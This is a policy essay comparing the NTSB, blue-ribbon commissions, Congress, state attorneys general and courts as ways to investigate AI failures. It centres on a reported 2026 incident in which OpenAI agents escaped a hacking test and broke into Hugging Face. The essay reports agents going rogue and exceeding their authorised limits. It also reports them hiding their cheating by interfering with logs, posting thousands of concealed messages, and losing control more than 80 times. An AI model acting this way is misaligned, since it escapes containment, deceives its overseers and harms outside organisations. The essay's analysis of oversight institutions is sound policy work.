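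Airlines are a better case for the board, because it investigates every serious airline accident in the country. But new technology could also explain some of the improvement in airline safety. Jet engines, which are much more reliable than piston engines, were already replacing them before the board was created in 1967. Airlines later gained flight simulators, better weather radar and instruments that warn pilots of high ground. Flying also became safer in other rich countries, but most of them have their own accident investigators, so that comparison is weak evidence either way.

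Individual recommendations provide better evidence than the overall trend. In December 1978 a United Airlines jet ran out of fuel and crashed near Portland, Oregon, killing ten people. The captain had been absorbed in a landing gear problem, and the other crew members had mentioned the fuel without insisting that he act. The board recommended training captains to listen and junior crew to speak up, and airlines around the world eventually adopted such training. NASA researchers were already developing the same idea, so the board deserves only part of the credit. Still, it identified a weakness in crew communication that a finding of "pilot error" would have missed.

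The board has therefore very probably saved lives, but the statistics don't show how many. Whether the method would work in finance is also less clear than Fielding and colleagues suggest. Crash investigators have wreckage, recordings and thousands of uneventful flights for comparison. The financial crisis happened once, and economists still disagree about how much interest rates mattered. A board with the NTSB's procedures could have corrected the count of risky mortgages much earlier, but it would have struggled as much as the commission did to determine the role of interest rates.

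For an investigator, AI incidents look more like plane crashes than like the 2008 financial crisis, which nobody can rerun with tighter lending rules. Agents leave logs of their actions, and engineers can often run the same model in the same environment many times to see how frequently it misbehaves.

### The Washington mid-air collision

On 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. It was the deadliest US aviation disaster since 2001, and politicians were offering explanations for it within a day.

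President Trump conceded he did not know the cause, but suggested that diversity programmes under his Democratic predecessors had lowered standards at the FAA. Some Democrats pointed to the Trump administration's federal hiring freeze and the FAA's lack of a permanent head. Trump also wrote that the helicopter had been flying too high. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, would not speculate and said the board would look at the people, the machines and the environment.

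Trump was right that the Black Hawk was flying too high. The limit on that stretch of the helicopter route was 200 feet, and the Black Hawk was at roughly 280 feet when it hit the jet. An investigator with a narrow rule for when to stop investigating could have blamed the crew and ended there, but the board also examined what would have happened at 200 feet. In March 2025 it reported that a helicopter flying at the permitted height could pass only about 75 feet below an airliner landing on the runway that the jet was approaching. It also counted more than 15,000 occasions in just over three years when helicopters and airliners had come close to each other near the airport. The FAA had access to these data before the crash. Before completing its final report, the board issued urgent recommendations to close the route whenever that runway was in use.

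The board held its public meeting on the causes in the last week of January 2026. It described a "cascade of failures" and judged the accident "100% preventable" (Starling Insights, *How Systemic Failures Caused a Deadly Aircraft Collision*, 2026). Shepardson reports that the board found the FAA had allowed helicopters to fly close to the airport without safeguards to keep them apart from airliners. The FAA had also failed to review its data or act on recommendations to move the helicopters away. Neither diversity hiring nor the hiring freeze was among these causes. The board also found multiple failures in the system the FAA uses to manage safety risks, according to Sen. Mark Warner's office (2026). The final report came out on 17 February (House Armed Services Committee, *Aviation Safety Bill to Address Factors in DCA Crash*, 2026) and contained 74 findings and 50 recommendations (NTSB,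 2026).

The board took about a year to produce its account, even though the President dismissed one of its members in the meantime. The account suited neither party, because the FAA had neglected the problem under presidents of both. Members of Congress broadly accepted the diagnosis. The Senate had already passed one bill, the ROTOR Act, unanimously in December 2025, and the House passed a rival bill by 396 votes to 10 in April 2026. The financial commission had a harder task because its findings bore directly on a major law that one party had just passed and the other wanted to repeal. The board's findings about helicopter routes did not affect any comparable law.

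### What happened to the recommendations

Despite agreement on the causes, people still disagree about what to do. The main dispute is over ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast their positions. Many aircraft must already carry the transmitter, ADS-B Out. The board wants them to carry a receiver as well, ADS-B In, which shows pilots nearby traffic and can sound a warning. Homendy says it could have alerted the jet's pilots 59 seconds before the collision and the helicopter's crew 48 seconds before.

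In Roll Call's *NTSB chair says Senate bill could have prevented DC air crash* (2026), Homendy says the accident would not have happened if the Senate's bill had been law. That is probably a reasonable guess, but the pilots would still have had to notice the alert, understand it and turn in time.

The ROTOR Act fell one vote short of the two-thirds majority it needed under the House's fast-track procedure. The sponsors of the House's ALERT Act said that it addressed all 50 recommendations. In a letter to the committee, the NTSB disagreed and said it could not support the bill as introduced, partly because the text did not require ADS-B In wherever ADS-B Out is mandatory. Although the board cannot vote on a bill, its objection led the committees' leaders to meet with it over several weeks and revise the text in March.

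The board has had less success with the FAA. In September 2026 it judged the agency's replies to 11 of 33 recommendations unacceptable. The FAA had ordered controllers to keep helicopters and airliners apart. It had reviewed helicopter routes in four cities and was working on six more, but it had not told the board whether it intended to write a rule requiring ADS-B In. The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, told Reuters that the agency could move ahead without Congress but would prefer direction from lawmakers.

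A third is a poor result after a crash that killed 67 people, although the board grades responses to its own advice and does not have to pay for new receivers. Twenty months after the collision, Homendy was still asking Congress for a law. An AI board with the same powers could explain a failure convincingly, and the developer or the regulator could still do only part of what it recommended.

### The companies inside the investigation

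An obvious objection to the party system is that it lets the aircraft manufacturer's experts help gather the facts about a crash their company may have caused. They learn early what interests the investigators, while the victims' families have no experts taking part. The company also knows that those facts may later come up in court.

The board commissioned the research organisation RAND to study the problem. In *Safety in the Skies*, Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues (2000) concluded that the party process usually works well, despite inherent conflicts of interest that may compromise an investigation's integrity or appear to. They were at least as worried about the board itself, which lacked training, equipment and facilities and had poor control of information. They recommended strengthening the party process, modernising the board's investigative methods and stating the causes of accidents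 more fully. An investigator with few experts and no good laboratory has to take more of what the manufacturer says on trust.

The best-known failure of the party system came in the investigation of TWA flight 800, a Boeing 747 that exploded off Long Island in July 1996, killing all 230 people aboard. The investigators concluded that fuel vapour in the centre tank had exploded, most likely because of a short circuit outside the tank. Air-conditioning units under the tank had helped heat the fuel. Boeing had studied the heating of that tank in 1980 for the US Air Force, which flew a military version of the 747. It did not give the board the study until 1999, nearly three years into the investigation. Boeing said the military side of the company had done the study and the people helping to investigate the crash had not known about it.

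Boeing's explanation may be true, but it is not very reassuring. The board could have subpoenaed the study, but it would first have had to suspect that the study existed. Excluding Boeing from the investigation would not have helped either, because the study would still have been in Boeing's files. The missing study did not lead the board to the wrong cause, since the board had already identified the tank as a hazard and recommended changes in December 1996, but it left investigators without earlier evidence that the heating was a known problem. The FAA did not require airlines to make such tanks less flammable until 2008.

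The TWA case is therefore a reason to keep manufacturers in the investigation while giving the board enough expertise to know what to ask them for. Penalties for withholding relevant research would also help. The board would find it harder to get this expertise for AI, because most of the people who understand an unreleased model work for the company that trained it.

The parties to an AI incident may also be less able to check one another's accounts than the parties to an aviation accident. In the July break-in, Hugging Face had its own records and engineers, and good reason to challenge a flattering account from OpenAI. But when one of Anthropic's models submitted visa applications to the State Department, no rival manufacturer or union had its own evidence about how the model worked. For incidents like that, a board would need to bring in outside researchers to do the checking.

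### Proposals for an AI safety board

CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) included an early proposal for an independent investigation agency. Dixon and Frase also wanted AI companies to build systems that would support the agency's work. They cited flight recorders as an example and suggested that an AI equivalent might capture the system's environment or a "snapshot" of the model's technical data during an incident. They acknowledged that companies would worry about trade secrets and security, and left the definition of a significant incident to later work.

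The Hugging Face break-in led to new calls for an investigation, but at first few people asked for a permanent body. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Leaders Letter on OpenAI Hugging Face Incident* (2026), sent on 30 July, urged President Trump to investigate that one incident with the support of independent auditors. The signatories wanted to know how the breach occurred, whether safeguards and reporting were adequate, and how to prevent a repeat. The NTSB asks similar questions about crashes, but the letter did not mention the NTSB or propose a standing board. A day later, Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026) asked for a congressional investigation.

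The comparison with plane crashes became more common after OpenAI and the evaluation organisation METR published their reports. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) asks why OpenAI did not preserve about 10% of the logs of the agents' activity, and why it did not let the outside investigators use the internal model largely responsible for the attack. It cites Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer restricted a crash investigation like this. The article calls for a regulator with the power to investigate and compel cooperation, which would combine regulation and investigation, two jobs that the NTSB model separates.

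Arnold and Llerena, of the Institute for Law & AI, made the fullest case for such a board in The Guardian on 8 September. According to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026), they proposed a federal body, modelled on the NTSB, that could compel documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and work with outside experts such as METR. They argued that no agency had both the mandate and the expertise to establish the technical facts, and that everyone who had examined the incident so far had done so with OpenAI's consent.

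The proposal also addresses developers' likely objections. Investigations would open only when a clear trigger was met and would cover only the incident itself. The law would protect certain confidential information, and one agency would have priority so that a company did not face several inquiries at once. The choice of trigger matters a great deal. California officials decided that the Hugging Face break-in fell below the state's reporting threshold, so a board that used the same threshold might not have been able to investigate the case that prompted the proposal. The federal definition of a control incident would be a better starting point because it does not require anyone to have been hurt.

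### Bills before Congress

Some members of Congress are willing to copy the NTSB in other fields. AIP's *National Weather Safety Board Act* (2026) describes a House bill from March, with one co-sponsor from each party, that would create a board to investigate certain major disasters. Most of the AI bills would not create a board like this.

Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside the federal standards institute to develop technical evaluations and best practices. Some of its members could come from AI developers. Companies and others could voluntarily report incidents to the institute, but the bill would not assign the board to investigate them.

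Other bills focus on reports and audits. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require independent audits and transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, says that developers and members of the public could report incidents confidentially, but that employees who did so would have no whistleblower protection. Rep. Nathaniel Moran's bill would create a duty to report incidents and dangerous capabilities to the Secretary of Commerce, according to his office's *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*. *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*, posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, reports that six House members from both parties proposed security audits by accredited firms.

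Senator Bernie Sanders would go much further than any of them. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that his bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI and create a cabinet department to police the industry. That department would be a regulator rather than an accident board. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies also left an accident board out of the minimum demands they sent to the Senate on 16 September, which centred on binding standards and mandatory independent audits.

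The closest proposal to an AI safety board now before Congress is a bipartisan bill for a cyber and AI review board, reported on 18 November in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026). A review board can be much weaker than the NTSB. Experts from government and industry served on the Cyber Safety Review Board, which studied major cyberattacks until the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025. ExecutiveGov's *Senators Call for Reestablishment of Cyber Attack Investigation Group* describes an appeal by four Democratic senators to bring it back. The old board's members served part-time and it had no subpoena power, so it depended on the companies it reviewed to hand over evidence. If Congress gives the new board the same limits, OpenAI could still decide which logs and models the new board's investigators see.

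## The case for a politically appointed commission

A safety board can explain why two aircraft collided, but it has no mandate to decide whether a president responded properly to a warning, or how much risk a country should accept for the sake of a new technology. Before 11 September 2001, two presidents had to decide whether to strike al-Qaeda's camps in Afghanistan. An engineer is no better qualified than anyone else to judge those decisions. Former governors and members of Congress have at least made decisions of that sort, and if people from both parties reach the same verdict, the public has some reason to trust it.

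Supporters of commissions also argue that members with political standing can get recommendations adopted, whereas the FAA can reject the NTSB's advice for years. And politicians can design a commission around an event that no agency foresaw. The September 11 attacks involved immigration, intelligence, air defence and the evacuation of skyscrapers, and no existing board covered all of them. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Use of Advisory Commissions Following Crises* (2020) notes that a commission can bring together expertise that Congress may lack.

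### The 9/11 Commission

The main success supporters cite is the 9/11 Commission, which Congress created in November 2002 under pressure from the victims' families. President Bush initially opposed it. He appointed the chairman, Democratic leaders appointed the vice chairman, and each party had five of the ten seats. Serving officials and legislators could not be members. Bush's first choice as chairman, Henry Kissinger, stepped down after 16 days because the families wanted him to name his consulting firm's clients. Thomas Kean, a former Republican governor of New Jersey, replaced him. The vice chairman was Lee Hamilton, a former Democratic congressman.

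In the introduction to a survey of six congressional commissions for the legal website Just Security, Wright calls the 9/11 Commission the "gold standard". The survey contrasts the commission's even split between the parties with the six-to-four split on the financial crisis inquiry. But Kean did not think an even split would produce agreement. In The New Republic's *When Government Writes History*, he says the commission was "set up to fail", because the most partisan people in each party chose five members and wanted a report in the middle of a presidential election.

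The commission was also short of money. It began with about $3 million, according to *Birth of the 9/11 Commission*. Kean asked for $11 million more, and Time reported that the White House had left the request out of its Iraq spending bill. Its budget eventually reached $15 million, which paid for a staff of nearly 80.

Getting evidence took longer. In July 2003, the *First Interim Report* (Kean and Hamilton, 2003) listed which agencies were cooperating and which were not. The commission had sent 44 sets of document requests to 16 agencies, and most of the documents had not yet arrived. Kean and Hamilton described the problems with the Defense Department as "becoming particularly serious". They also objected that the administration wanted an agency representative present whenever the commission interviewed a serving official.

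The commission could issue subpoenas but issued only three, to the Defense Department, the FAA and New York City. Miller explains in *The Hurdles of Inquiry* that the two chairmen preferred negotiation to long court battles that they might have lost. In early 2004 the White House agreed to let a small team read the President's Daily Briefs, the CIA's intelligence summaries for the president, and report back to the other commissioners. One brief, from August 2001, was titled "bin Laden Determined to Strike in US".

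The commission did not receive everything it requested, although KRDO, a Colorado television station, reported the Republican commissioner Slade Gorton as saying that it had, but "always after a lot of resistance". The CIA never let the commissioners question the captured plotters or speak to their interrogators. The commissioners could only submit questions, and they had no control over whether anyone asked them. It later emerged that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of interrogations without telling the commission that they existed. The NTSB had faced the same problem with Boeing's fuel tank study in the TWA investigation.

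### How ten people signed one report

Philip Zelikow, the executive director, and his senior adviser, the historian Ernest May, planned the report as a narrative history. May (2005), in *Why the 9-11 Commission Succeeded*, says that government reports usually start from findings and arrange the evidence to fit. Hamilton thought a history would at least delay a partisan split, because the commissioners could debate what had happened before turning to their conclusions. Zelikow and May had a detailed outline by mid-March 2003. They and the chairmen kept it from the other commissioners at first because they feared that an early argument about its structure would turn partisan.

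The staff then published 17 reports on parts of the story during the hearings, so much of the factual account was public months before the final report. In the financial crisis inquiry, by contrast, commissioners were still waiting for a complete draft in the last weeks.

Elizabeth Drew, who spoke to several commissioners for The New York Review of Books, reports that the commission went through the final draft page by page, much of it four to six times. The members settled disputes over wording by discussion and took no votes. Most of them wanted a unanimous report because they thought a divided one would have little effect. In *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels*, the political scientist Jordan Tama (2011) points out that a legislator on a congressional committee can win publicity by breaking ranks, while a commissioner usually has little to gain from it. The members had also come to like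 one another. When Bush's attorney general blamed one of the Democrats, Jamie Gorelick, for failed counterterrorism policies, her Republican colleagues defended her.

All ten members of the 9/11 Commission signed its 567-page report in July 2004, without dissent. The report's two best-known proposals were a director of national intelligence, to make the agencies share information, and a national counterterrorism centre. President Bush and the leaders of the congressional intelligence committees initially resisted both, but gave way to public support. The commissioners kept lobbying with private money after the commission closed, and Congress enacted both proposals that December.

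Congress gave the new director much less power over budgets and staff than the commission had wanted. The former commissioners graded the government's progress a year later and awarded five Fs and twelve Ds. Still, very few investigators of any kind have prompted a reorganisation on that scale.

### What the commissioners left out

The 9/11 commissioners decided not to blame individuals so that all of them would sign the report. They also declined to say whether anyone could have prevented the attacks, although Kean and Hamilton had both said publicly that it might have been possible. The report lists ten opportunities that the Clinton and Bush administrations missed. Drew objects that the two administrations' missed opportunities were not equivalent, because Clinton's advisers were alert to al-Qaeda but hesitant, while Bush's were not much engaged with terrorism.

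Some of the sharpest criticism of the report came from inside the commission. May called it "probably too balanced". He said it treated both presidents indulgently, avoided the question of whether American foreign policy had fed the anger behind the attacks, and set contradictory statements side by side without helping readers choose between them. The commission's general counsel, Daniel Marcus, told the reporter Philip Shenon that it had softened its criticism to achieve unanimity, according to History News Network. Holland's *An Old Schism Haunts the 9/11 Commission* calls the result a "bipartisan dive".

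Shenon made a more serious charge in a book about the commission. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inside the 9/11 Commission*, he claimed that some investigators believed Zelikow had repeatedly tried to play down the Bush administration's failures. Former commissioners and staff disputed this. But Zelikow had written a book with Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser, whose work the commission was examining. Even if he was fair, he was a poor choice for an inquiry that needed both parties to trust its staff.

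The commissioners were timid in their verdicts, as the critics say, but they were much braver about facts. They reported finding no "collaborative operational relationship" between Iraq and al-Qaeda, which contradicted one of the administration's main arguments for war. They also made clear that no document supported Vice President Cheney's claim that Bush had approved the order to shoot down hijacked planes before Cheney gave it. Republicans accepted both passages. People of opposing politics may find it easier to agree on an awkward fact than on how much it mattered, but an investigator who only lists facts has not fully explained a failure.

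### Three Mile Island and Columbia

Two other temporary bodies were more willing to assign fault, at least to institutions. In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. President Carter appointed a commission of 12 under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. Its members included a nuclear engineer, a state governor, a union president and a woman who lived near the plant.

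The immediate causes of the Three Mile Island accident were a valve that stuck open and operators who misread the situation and cut back the cooling water. The Kemeny commission also asked why trained operators would do that. It found that a valve had stuck open at an Ohio reactor 18 months earlier and that operators there had made a similar mistake. An engineer at the company that built both reactors had urged his colleagues to warn other plants, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island. The commission concluded that the main problems lay with people and organisations, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and that their attitudes had to change.

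The Kemeny commission reported within seven months of the accident. Carter rejected its proposal to replace the regulator's five commissioners with a single head, though he gave their chairman more power. The industry founded an institute to inspect plants and improve training. But the Kemeny commission's members could not agree on the largest policy question, whether to pause the construction of new reactors.

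The Columbia Accident Investigation Board was less political. The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. NASA's administrator set up the board that day under a plan the agency already had. Members of Congress complained that NASA was choosing its own investigators, so NASA loosened its control and the board added outside members, including a Nobel Prize-winning physicist.

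A piece of insulating foam had hit Columbia's left wing during launch. The board fired foam at a real wing panel and made a hole about 40 centimetres across, which settled the physical cause. It also found that managers had stopped treating foam strikes as dangerous because they happened so often, and had turned down engineers' requests for pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit. The board concluded that NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam. It traced part of that culture to tight budgets and schedules, for which it held the White House and Congress partly responsible.

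The Columbia investigation weakens the argument that only politicians can examine political causes. Most of its members were military officers, safety specialists and scientists, and they traced the accident's causes as far as the federal budget. The argument is stronger where the regulator's own decisions are in question. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, an opinion article in The Hill cited the Kemeny commission as a precedent for an independent national inquiry, even though aviation already has the NTSB. The article argued that existing investigations were too narrow to examine how Boeing had designed the aircraft and how the FAA had certified it.

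### When commissions lead to reform

Success stories are a poor guide to what commissions usually achieve. For his book *Terrorism and National Security Reform*, Tama studied all 51 US national security commissions that reported between 1981 and 2006, and conducted 209 interviews. He measured each commission's influence by checking whether the government adopted its main proposals within two years, and by asking commission members, staff and government officials to rate its effect on policy from one to five.

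Holsti, Dahl and colleagues (2012), in *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16*, report a median score of 2.95. The 9/11 Commission scored highest, at 4.61, and a commission on women in the armed forces scored lowest, at 1.33.

Tama found that commissions had more influence when politicians created them after a disaster or scandal, because a crisis makes the existing policy unpopular and officials need a proposal to rally around. Commissions appointed by a president or department did better than those Congress created, since they started sooner and were less polarised. A narrow mandate also helped members agree and campaign for their proposals. More than two-thirds of the commissions he studied were unanimous.

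In 2004, President George W. Bush appointed a commission to examine why US intelligence had wrongly concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. He wanted to defuse the issue before an election, and the commission's mandate did not cover how his White House had used the intelligence. Yet the commission led him to reorganise parts of the FBI and the Justice Department over the objections of senior officials.

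Tama measured whether governments adopted a commission's ideas, not whether its explanation was correct or its ideas worked, which limits what a designer of investigations can learn from his findings. The ratings are also shaky. Loch Johnson, a reviewer in the roundtable, noted that some scores rest on as few as two interviews and that the median is six. A terrorism commission in 2000 scored 3.08 although the government adopted none of its main proposals in the next year and a half, while the intelligence commission on which Johnson had worked scored only 2.78. Johnson had an interest in the comparison, but so did the commission members who rated their own work. The most influential commission had a broad mandate and came from Congress, so Tama's conditions for influence are tendencies at most.

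Other researchers are less optimistic. *September 11 and postcrisis investigation* (2010), a chapter on the 9/11 Commission, says inquiries after a crisis rarely produce substantial reform. In Britain, the Institute for Government's *How government inquiries succeed* (2025) finds that inquiries have become longer and more expensive, while governments too often fail to make the recommended changes. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success, since getting a government to adopt a proposal is much easier than getting the proposal carried out well.

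### Whether an inquiry changes whom people blame

Critics often suspect politicians of appointing inquiries to escape blame. *If They Get It Right* (Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2006) tested this in two experiments with 474 UK citizens, who read a fictional news story about an arthritis drug that the Department of Health had approved and then been slow to withdraw.

In the first experiment, one group also read that the health minister had appointed a judge to lead a public inquiry. The announcement did not significantly change how responsible people held the minister. *Scything the grass* (Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2007), a later study of 40 British events, found that appointing an inquiry did not make media attention fade faster either.

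The second experiment tested the effect of an inquiry's findings. People read a paragraph that either cleared or criticised the department. Some believed it came from the judge's report and others believed the same wording came from a politician's speech. People who read the criticism held the government more responsible than those who read the defence, with average scores of 7.69 and 6.97. The paragraph had no more effect when people believed it came from the judge than when they believed it came from the politician.

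People found the judge more credible than the politicians, but mainly when the judge was critical. On a ten-point scale, the judge's critical report scored 6.22 for credibility and the report clearing the department scored 4.13. The minister's defence scored 3.85 and the opposition leader's attack 3.77. A judge who cleared the department was hardly more credible than the minister. Sulitzeanu-Kenan calls this "conditional credibility" and sees the same pattern in the 2003 Hutton Inquiry into the death of David Kelly, a government weapons scientist. Commentators praised Lord Hutton as fearless until his report largely cleared the government, and then ridiculed him.

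More charitably, the readers may have trusted the judge who seemed to be right, since they thought the criticism was more accurate than the defence. The experiment also used only one story, and its inquiry was led by a single judge, so it cannot show whether Americans would believe an unwelcome finding signed by five Republicans and five Democrats. But it is a reason not to assume that an impartial chairman will persuade people who have already made up their minds.

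### Commissions and safety boards compared

*Institutional Mechanisms for Investigating the Regulatory Implications of a Major Crisis* (2017) compares the commission of inquiry with the safety board. It is a chapter in *Policy Shock*, a book edited by Edward Balleisen, Lori Bennear and two colleagues about how governments respond to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises. The book draws on a Duke University project whose researchers interviewed officials at the NTSB and the Chemical Safety Board, a smaller US body that investigates industrial chemical accidents. According to Bass Connections' *Regulatory Disaster Scene Investigation*, the researchers also asked officials in finance, energy and environmental protection whether a safety board could work in their fields.

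In *Role of Independent Investigatory Agencies in Crises*, presented at a conference while the research was under way, Bennear (2014) asked what a standing agency gains and loses relative to one-off commissions, and whether one board could cover several industries. The two American boards are both permanent and independent of the regulators, yet the NTSB has thrived and the Chemical Safety Board has faltered. Bennear quotes a document from a 2014 House hearing that blamed the chemical board's chairman for driving away its experienced investigators. She concluded that independence is "necessary, but not sufficient", and that leadership and relationships with industry and regulators matter too.

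A permanent board can lose the expertise that is supposed to be its main advantage over a commission. Each commission has to recruit its own experts, but a bad chairman harms only one inquiry. However, a commission has no time to build relationships with industry and no future investigations in which it could reward a company for cooperating, so it depends more heavily than a board on subpoenas and publicity.

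### A commission on an AI failure

The Hugging Face break-in raises some questions that a technical board could answer, such as how the agents escaped and how often the same models would do it again. Other questions are about policy. Someone had to decide that testing a model's hacking skills with its filters off was worth the risk to outsiders. An investigator might also ask whether competition with other developers shortened the preparations, and whether the government should have set rules for such tests. If a released model caused a disaster, the decision to release it would be central. Engineers could establish what the company knew at the time, but how much danger the public should bear in exchange for a useful product is a political judgement.

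The inquiry would include the government's own conduct. Federal officials have relied on voluntary commitments and, in November, favoured leniency towards companies that report incidents. A commission might find that this policy encouraged candour or carelessness. Tama's results favour executive-appointed commissions, but here the president would be choosing the people who judge his own policy, and he could leave it out of their mandate, as Bush did in 2004. A commission created by Congress and split evenly between the parties would be slower but more credible.

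A politically appointed commission might also never be created. In January 2021, Tama argued in Good Authority's *Members of Congress want a commission to investigate the Capitol invasion* that a commission could avoid the partisan fighting of a congressional inquiry. Leaders of both parties had suggested one, but Senate Republicans blocked the bill that May. British ministers have even more control. The Nuffield Foundation's *New report urges overhaul of UK public inquiries system* notes that they alone decide whether to set up a public inquiry, although they are often responsible for the institutions it would examine.

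Delay would be especially damaging in an AI investigation. The 9/11 Commission began work more than a year after the attacks and reported nearly three years after them. In that time, a developer could replace the model several times and lose many of the logs, as OpenAI lost some from the July break-in. A commission could still examine the decisions of executives and officials, whose memos and memories last longer, but only if someone else had already secured the logs and the model.

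## The case for legislators, prosecutors and courts

A new safety board or commission for AI would need a law or a presidential order before it could start work. Congressional committees and state attorneys general can already issue subpoenas. They also moved quickly after the Hugging Face break-in. Ten days after OpenAI admitted that the agents were its own, members of Congress were asking the company for an explanation.

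Legislators, prosecutors and courts can act faster than a safety board, and they can also make somebody pay for a failure that the board could only explain. A developer that skimps on a sandbox keeps the savings, while strangers bear much of the cost if its agents get out. If courts make the developer pay for the damage, it has a reason to spend more on containment before the next test. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, made the same point when he said "if you break it, you pay for it" (Liu 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

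The response to the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes shows what legislators and prosecutors can do. A House committee obtained damaging internal messages from Boeing, and in December 2020 Congress tightened the rules for certifying aircraft. A month later Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA. Of that, $500 million went to a fund for the victims' families. No accident board could have secured such a settlement. But only one Boeing employee, a former chief technical pilot, stood trial, and a jury acquitted him. The threat of punishment may therefore deter companies more than the people who make decisions inside them.

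Lawsuits also give plaintiffs a strong motive to challenge the company's account. Their lawyers can demand internal documents and question engineers under oath, and the company's lawyers can dispute the plaintiffs' interpretation of the answers. But most suits settle before trial, and the public may never see the evidence. Voters can remove a senator (or, in most states, an attorney general) who neglects a dangerous company or harasses an innocent one, but they cannot vote out members of the NTSB.

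### What Congress asked

The first request came on 31 July, when Andy Ogles, the Republican chairman of a House cybersecurity subcommittee, and Delia Ramirez, its senior Democrat, asked OpenAI for a briefing in a letter posted by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026). They wanted to know why the company had apparently failed to notice the attack while it was happening.

Representative Greg Casar of Texas and 28 other House Democrats followed on 10 August with a letter containing 23 questions and a request to publish the logs (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). The letter covers the timeline, the models' identities, the monitoring and the instructions the agents received. The signatories also asked how often in the past year an agent inside OpenAI had acted outside its authorised limits, and what the company still did not know.

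OpenAI answered on 31 August, a week after the deadline. According to Casar (2026), the company referred him to a conference presentation, a blog post and reports by the outside researchers, Hugging Face and the software company JFrog. It did not release the logs. In a footnote, it acknowledged earlier incidents in May and June but did not describe them or say how many there were. Casar called the response insufficient and set a new deadline of 15 September. His group belonged to the minority party in the House, so it could not compel OpenAI to comply.

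Hawley had more authority, because he chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management. He opened a formal investigation in a letter that Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* dates to 9 September. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, 16 questions and demanded a wide range of documents by 1 October. Hawley called it "reckless" that the company had not taken more drastic action once its researchers knew the agents had gone rogue. He also complained that OpenAI had redacted important details from its report.

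On the same day, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, sent OpenAI seven questions, with answers due on 24 September. Blumenthal (2026) asked for a list of every escape and an explanation of how the company had missed nearly 20,000 messages that its agents had posted on an abandoned German website. He also asked whether OpenAI had restricted the outside researchers' data and why it had since released GPT-6 Astra, a model it described as harder to monitor.

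In a short public reply to the senators, an OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had conducted an extensive investigation and published a detailed report, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). Altman declined to appear at Hawley's hearing on 30 September. OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the previous Friday and had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

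The senators still learned a good deal at the hearing from Chris Painter, the president of METR. He testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents and that roughly 700 had taken part in compromising Hugging Face. He said the agents had spent days trying to hide their cheating, partly by interfering with logs. METR knew this because OpenAI had let it investigate. The committee's best evidence therefore came from a review that OpenAI could have refused.

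As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that Hawley has subpoenaed Altman, or that OpenAI has given Hawley, Blumenthal or Casar full answers. None of the three appears to have published findings.

### What the states asked

Fifteen Republican attorneys general, led by Brenna Bird of Iowa, wrote to OpenAI on 3 August. They listed 11 kinds of material for the company to preserve and warned that a court could punish it for losing any of them (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They also demanded that OpenAI not retaliate against whistleblowers, and told it to stop internal tests that prompt models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show that it ran them safely.

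Alabama went further and issued a subpoena on 20 August. Its attorney general, Steve Marshall, announced it four days later. The Alabama Attorney General's *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation, Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) contains 16 requests, including requests for all documents about the break-in and the test that led to it, a description of the safety measures, and records of any other intrusion by an OpenAI agent.

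The state relied on a consumer protection law, but The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* points out that none of the requests mentions consumers in Alabama, which would be an obvious ground for OpenAI to object. The article also notes that the subpoena states no penalty. OpenAI had until 14 September to respond, and neither side appears to have made public what OpenAI handed over. Ashley Taylor, a lawyer quoted in Troutman Pepper Locke's *OpenAI Subpoenaed Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), expected Alabama to share the answers with other states and look for material that could support a legal claim.

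California was the first to sue OpenAI over the break-in. State officials had found that it fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting, but on 16 November Attorney General Rob Bonta, a Democrat, sued under older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Bonta wants a judge to order changes at the company and make it give up any profits from risky practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that he was singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

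Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he says it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. He still seems to have learned more with his subpoenas than 29 members of Congress did with a letter. He says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Casar had asked a similar question in August and received no number. The complaint's opening pages do not define a loss of control, and no court has yet tested the claim.

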